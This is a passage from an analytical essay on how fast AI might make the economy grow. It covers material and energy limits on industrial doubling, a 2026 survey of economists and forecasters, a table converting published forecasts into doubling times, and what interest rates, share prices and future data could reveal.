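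Below a grade of about 0.1%, however, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them takes an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. MacAskill and Moorhouse overlook this when they say that 15% of the copper in the Earth's crust would supply enough solar panels for a hundredfold increase in energy use. By their own figures, 0.015% would be enough, but nearly all of the crust's copper is in ordinary rock.

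Computer chips may be a harder problem than metals. A commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* expects chip production to be the main bottleneck because it is extremely complex and takes years to expand. Binder doubts this because chips are a small share of the equipment industry needs, though he admits that his broad industry categories could hide the problem. Even with a small share of spending, chips could limit growth if nothing can replace them.

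Another commenter asks who would buy a car every other day. One reply is that arms races have no natural limit. Binder also expects competition to keep reinvestment high. If two equal countries could each grow at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year, but one reinvested everything and the other only half, the first would produce about twice as much as the second after two years.

### Energy payback and the shortest possible doubling

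A solar panel has to produce as much energy as went into making it before it can power the production of another. If this takes P years, and all the energy goes into making more panels, their number can't double in less than P × ln 2 years. For present solar technology, Binder puts P at about 1.6 years, so the shortest doubling time is 1.1 years. Given the limits of other industries as well, an economy running on solar power would take at least 1.4 years to double.

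Much of the material in a modern solar panel helps it survive outdoors for 25 years. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder designs a thin plastic panel that lasts one year, along with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line. In about ten days, the whole system generates as much energy as it took to make. Once he includes the factories and production delays, the system could double every 16 days.

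This is a lower limit for energy production alone, and the design depends on unproven parts. Nobody makes its solar cells on a large scale, and researchers have tested a catalyst in its batteries for only hundreds of hours. Known reserves of iodine and caesium would run out at around 100 terawatts, less than three doublings from today, unless engineers found other sources or changed the design. Binder says robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, could be harder to multiply than power plants.

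MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industry might eventually double in days or weeks, citing fruit flies, which can double their total mass in under a week, and duckweed, which can do so in under two days. But fruit flies live on food that other organisms have made, and industry has to do things that duckweed doesn't, such as making steel and sending electricity across a continent.

An economy that doubles faster can keep doubling for less time. In Hanson's example, twenty doublings of two years each would multiply output a million times in forty years. If energy use grew as fast as output, after 27 years it would equal all the sunlight reaching Earth. That would take 16 years at Binder's 1.2 years per doubling, and seven months at 16 days per doubling.

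## What growth do economists and forecasters expect from AI?

Most economists expect US output to keep growing by about 2.5% a year, which would double it in 28 years. Some people at AI companies expect 10–15% or more, a doubling every five to seven years. The best evidence of economists' views is a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute. The economists' forecast is slightly higher than most official and private forecasts of US growth in the next few years, which are close to 2.0%, a doubling in 35 years.

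### The 2026 survey

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, and 401 members of the US public. They had invited 4,866 experts, of whom about 3% finished, perhaps because the questions took eight hours on average.

Participants predicted average US growth for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, first using their own expectations about AI, then for each of three scenarios of what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and runs robots that can work in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable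 as a person.

| Group | Average chance of rapid AI progress | Median growth, 2045–2049 | Doubling time (years) | Median growth with rapid AI | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14% | 2.5% | 28 | 3.5% | 20 |
| AI industry and policy experts | 16% | 3.0% | 23 | 5.3% | 13 |
| Superforecasters | 13% | 2.5% | 28 | 4.0% | 18 |
| Public | 18% | 2.8% | 25 | 4.5% | 16 |

For economists and AI experts combined, the median forecast with rapid AI is 4.0% annual growth, which would double the economy in 18 years. The groups' forecasts differ less for 2025–2029, with medians of 2.4–2.5% overall and 3.3–3.7% with rapid AI.

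Forecasts varied more within each group than between the groups. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of economists predicted growth of 3.0–4.5% for the late 2040s, while the middle half of AI experts predicted 3.1–10%. A quarter of the AI experts thus expected output to double in 7.3 years or less. Individuals were also very unsure of their own forecasts. A typical economist's 80% range for the rapid scenario was 1–7%, which means doubling times from 70 years down to 10.

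Doubts about AI progress explain little of the economists' caution. Their median growth forecasts for the three scenarios, weighted by the scenarios' average probabilities, give 2.47% for 2025–2029, almost exactly their overall forecast. If rapid progress were certain, this would rise only to 3.3%. In a separate panel that answered some of the same questions in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the median in the main survey, but still predicted 2.5% growth.

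### Why they expect so little

The economists' most common reason was that new technology spreads slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity noticeably. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the survey, also lists ageing populations, falling immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some economists pointed out that no developed economy has sustained double-digit growth. Others thought rapid AI progress could reduce growth by causing war, unrest or large numbers of people to stop working.

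The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh these obstacles. A few doubted that US GDP would still be a useful measure, since it is unclear whether it would include an economy in space.

Slow adoption is a good reason to expect modest growth before 2030. The median economist thought generative AI would assist 10% of working hours by then, or 24% with rapid progress, up from about 3% in 2024. But slow adoption is a weaker reason to expect 3.5% growth in the late 2040s, when AI that can do almost any job would have been available for 15 years. Those forecasts require lasting obstacles, such as customers who insist on human service. The economists seem to expect such obstacles, since they predicted that 57% of the labour force would work in care and services by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Karger and colleagues suggest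 another explanation, that participants may have stayed too close to the historical figures shown beside each question.

### Published forecasts in a common unit

Some published forecasts give the growth that AI would add, and others give total growth. The table converts them all to total annual growth by assuming 2% growth without AI. Cunningham compiled most of the earlier estimates, but two figures in his "excess growth" column, Korinek and Suh's 18% and Epoch AI's 30%, are for total growth. The figures from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay *Situational Awareness*, are as quoted in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026). The newest scenarios come from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute.

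| Forecast or scenario | Place and period | Published figure | Addition or total | Total growth a year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US, ten years | TFP up 0.71% over the period | addition | 2.07% | 34 |
| Arnon | US, to 2035 | GDP up 1.5% by 2035 | addition | 2.15% | 33 |
| OECD (2025) | US and UK, ten years | labour productivity, 0.4–1.3 points a year | addition | 2.4–3.3% | 29–21 |
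| Goldman Sachs | US, ten years after wide adoption | labour productivity, nearly 1.5 points a year | addition | 3.5% | 20 |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | US, 2025–2029 | 2.5% a year | total | 2.5% | 28 |
| Moll and Imas | advanced economies, 10–15 years | 4–5% a year | total | 4–5% | 18–14 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | US, 2026–2030 | GDP up 1.6% by 2030 | addition | 2.4% | 29 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | US, 2026–2030 | GDP up 8.3% by 2030 | addition | 4.0% | 17 |
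| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | US, 2026–2030 | GDP up 32% by 2030 | addition | 9.4% | 7.7 |
| Amodei | advanced economies, no date given | 10–15% a year | total | 10–15% | 7.3–5.0 |
| Korinek and Suh | model economy, full automation within 20 years | 18% a year | total | 18% | 4.2 |
| Epoch AI's growth model | world, by 2035 | 30% a year | total | 30% | 2.6 |
| Aschenbrenner | no place given, the decade ahead | 30% a year "and beyond" | total | 30% or more | 2.6 or less |

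The rows still measure slightly different things. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity (TFP), which usually rises by less than output. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply TFP gains by about 1.5 to get labour productivity gains, which would convert Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year to 0.11. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth. That alone would compound to 16% in ten years, but GDP in their model ended up almost 30% higher.

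Several rows aren't predictions. Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for their scenarios, and Moll and Imas call 4–5% a reasonable baseline rather than a forecast. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, says he doesn't personally expect 30% average growth in the US over the next ten years.

Other statements are too vague for the table. 冷眸 (2026) reports in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* that the Financial Times polled 94 economists in October, and 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI within ten years, but "significantly" can't be converted into a doubling time. Moll and Imas also quote an Anthropic researcher, Sholto Douglas, who advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. They read this as growth of 100% a year, but the quotation doesn't include a time for each doubling, and two doublings in the decade would need growth of only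 15% a year.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, the public version of the scenarios, says that growth of 15% a year doubles the economy every 4.5 years, but with annual compounding it takes 5.0 years. A doubling time of 4.5 years corresponds to a continuously compounded rate of about 15.4%.

### A 25-fold difference that is really 250-fold

Anton Shenk's article in AI Frontiers describes Acemoglu's 0.71% and Korinek's 18% as a 25-fold difference, but the first is a gain over ten years and the second is growth in one year. As annual rates, they are 0.07% and 18%, which differ about 250-fold. Korinek's 18% also includes the growth that would happen without AI. Subtracting a 2% baseline leaves 16 points, about 225 times Acemoglu's annual figure. If we instead add the baseline to Acemoglu's figure, total growth is 2.07% a year, and Korinek's 18% is only about nine times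 as high. The two figures also describe different times, since Acemoglu's is an average for the next ten years and Korinek's depends on machines taking over all work.

Shenk also writes that by 2035 the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts "nears a quadrillion dollars". This is the total gap over ten years. If US output starts at $30 trillion in 2026, growth of 30% a year instead of 2% produces about $950 trillion more by the end of 2035, but only about $280 trillion of that comes in 2035 itself. Shenk adds that a quadrillion dollars exceeds a decade of current world output, but world output is about $120 trillion a year, so a quadrillion is a little over eight years' worth.

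### What divides the forecasts

Much of the difference between estimates comes from assumptions about how many tasks machines will take over. Acemoglu multiplies four numbers: the share of tasks AI can affect (20%), the share of those worth automating within ten years (23%), the labour cost saved by automating them (27%), and labour's share of total cost (about 57%). The result is a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel put other values into the same formula and get 0.68% a year, almost ten times as much. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* uses this contrast to show how much the result depends on the inputs.

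If AI automated every task and the cost saving stayed at 27%, Acemoglu's total would rise to only 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. Double-digit annual growth therefore needs much larger savings on each task, or feedback in which extra output pays for more machines and research. Epoch AI's model includes such feedback, but growth above 30% still requires machines to do about 50–70% of tasks, according to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*.

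Forecasters also disagree about how quickly firms will adopt AI. The OECD's economists noted that under 5% of US firms were using it in early 2024. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for ten years, but only after widespread adoption. It finds that productivity booms have historically started about 20 years after a breakthrough, when roughly half of businesses use the technology. Its forecast therefore implies very different growth by 2035 depending on when the ten years start.

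Automated research matters most in forecasts of the fastest growth. Korinek and colleagues find that it adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario, because research still depends on physical work. They call this a likely lower bound because their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. More than one reviewer also told them they might be underestimating the effect.

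These forecasts depend on how much better AI will get. Acemoglu took the figure of 20% of tasks from a 2023 study of language models, while Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024) considers systems that come close to mastering all cognitive work, including tasks that don't exist yet. Cunningham concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". The Anthropic scenarios support this, because nearly the same economic model produces all three. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and nearly a third in the extreme one.

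Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. In the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029, disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounts for 16% of the variance, and disagreement about which level will arrive accounts for 0.3%. (Most of the rest is each person's own uncertainty.)

Both conclusions can be right because they describe different people. The surveyed economists thought rapid AI would add only about a point to growth, so the probability they gave it had little effect on the growth they expected. Raising that probability from 7% to 20%, the range for the middle half of economists, raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. For someone who thinks rapid AI would bring 30% growth, the same change adds almost four points. Cunningham's compilation includes such people, and few of them took part in the survey.

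The way researchers ask the question may also affect the answer. In August, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. The typical answers, when entered into the model, imply that AI will make GDP 10% higher in 2030, adding about 2.4 percentage points to growth each year. When Karger and colleagues asked members of the public directly about growth, the median answer was total growth of 2.4%.

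Moll and Imas recommend asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then calculating the growth rate. Being twice as rich implies growth of 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich implies 16.6%. They expect this method to produce lower forecasts, and it probably would. But most people underestimate compounding, so the lower forecasts wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

### What interest rates and share prices imply

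People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so expected growth should push up interest rates. The standard formula is

r = ρ + θ × g

where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, g is growth in spending per person, and θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 1.7% a year gives an interest rate of 2.7%, and growth of 15% gives 16%.

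In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this reasoning to argue that financial markets didn't expect transformative AI soon. Someone certain that growth would jump to 30% in ten years' time would want a return of nearly 20% a year on a thirty-year inflation-linked bond. US bonds of that kind paid about 2.5% in 2025.

Low interest rates are good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but investors may still see a moderate chance of it. Suppose a thirty-year bond's payout would be almost worthless to people after explosive growth and worth its usual amount otherwise. A probability p of explosive growth then cuts the bond's price by the fraction p and raises its annual yield by −ln(1 − p) / 30. A 10% chance adds only 0.35 percentage points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing could easily hide. A 50% chance adds 2.3 points. Expecting human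 extinction would have the same effect, so a rise in yields wouldn't show which outcome investors expected.

There are other reasons to be cautious about using bond prices as evidence about growth from AI. Investors may share the surveyed economists' views, in which case the prices add no independent evidence. The gains from AI may also go to a minority. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, GDP is 32% higher but total labour income hardly changes. Workers who fear for their jobs might save more, which would lower interest rates. Heavy borrowing to build data centres could raise rates even if nobody expected faster growth.

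Share prices are even harder to interpret. If dividends grow as fast as spending and we ignore risk, the formula implies that a share is worth 1 / (ρ + (θ − 1) × g) times its yearly dividend. When θ is 1, growth doesn't affect this ratio, because higher interest rates cancel the benefit of faster-growing dividends. When θ is 2, raising growth from 1.7% to 15% cuts the price from 37 times the dividend to six. High prices for AI companies also don't require explosive growth. To be worth $1 trillion at 20 times its yearly profits, a company needs to earn $50 billion a year, about 0.04% of world output.

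Investment may be more informative, because companies lose money if they build too much. In Epoch AI's growth model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was about $25 trillion. Five of the largest US technology companies spent $448 billion on capital that year, less than a fiftieth of that amount. They may have doubted that growth would be as fast as in the model, or expected others to capture most of the benefit.

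### Which observations would favour each group

It will take years of GDP data to tell most of these forecasts apart. Five years of growth would raise output by 13% at 2.5% a year and by 18% at 3.3%, a gap that one severe recession could erase. Acemoglu's predicted gain of 0.07 percentage points a year would be too small to detect. Several years of growth above 5% would be strong evidence for the faster scenarios, unless the economy were recovering from a recession. But almost all the divergence between Korinek and colleagues' scenarios comes after 2027.

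So far the data fit the cautious forecasts. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper written mostly in June, finds that AI has had only a small effect on productivity growth, and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. Adoption is growing rapidly, but most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Faster adoption in hospitals and other heavily regulated workplaces would support Goldman Sachs' view over the OECD's, since the OECD expects regulation and slow-moving institutions to hold AI back.

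Labour's share of income could give an earlier signal than unemployment. It falls from 60% today to 59.4% by 2030 in the modest scenario, 56.1% in the substantial one and 45.2% in the extreme one. Unemployment reaches 4.6% in the substantial scenario, which is unremarkable, and nearly 12% in the extreme one. A drop of a point or two in labour's share would be weak evidence of AI's effect, because the share was already declining before generative AI.

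Shenk suggests watching wages. If copywriters' pay fell while pay for nurses and tradespeople held up, he thinks Acemoglu would be right that AI can do only easy tasks. But the same pattern appears in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where pay for knowledge work ends up 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI and pay for other work 34% higher. Distinguishing Acemoglu's view from this scenario would require looking at output as well as wages.

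Shenk's tests for automated research are more useful. The case for explosive growth would be much stronger if patents per dollar of research spending and the success rate of clinical trials both rose, and if discoveries began to increase with computing power rather than with the number of scientists. In May, he saw no such rise in scientific productivity.
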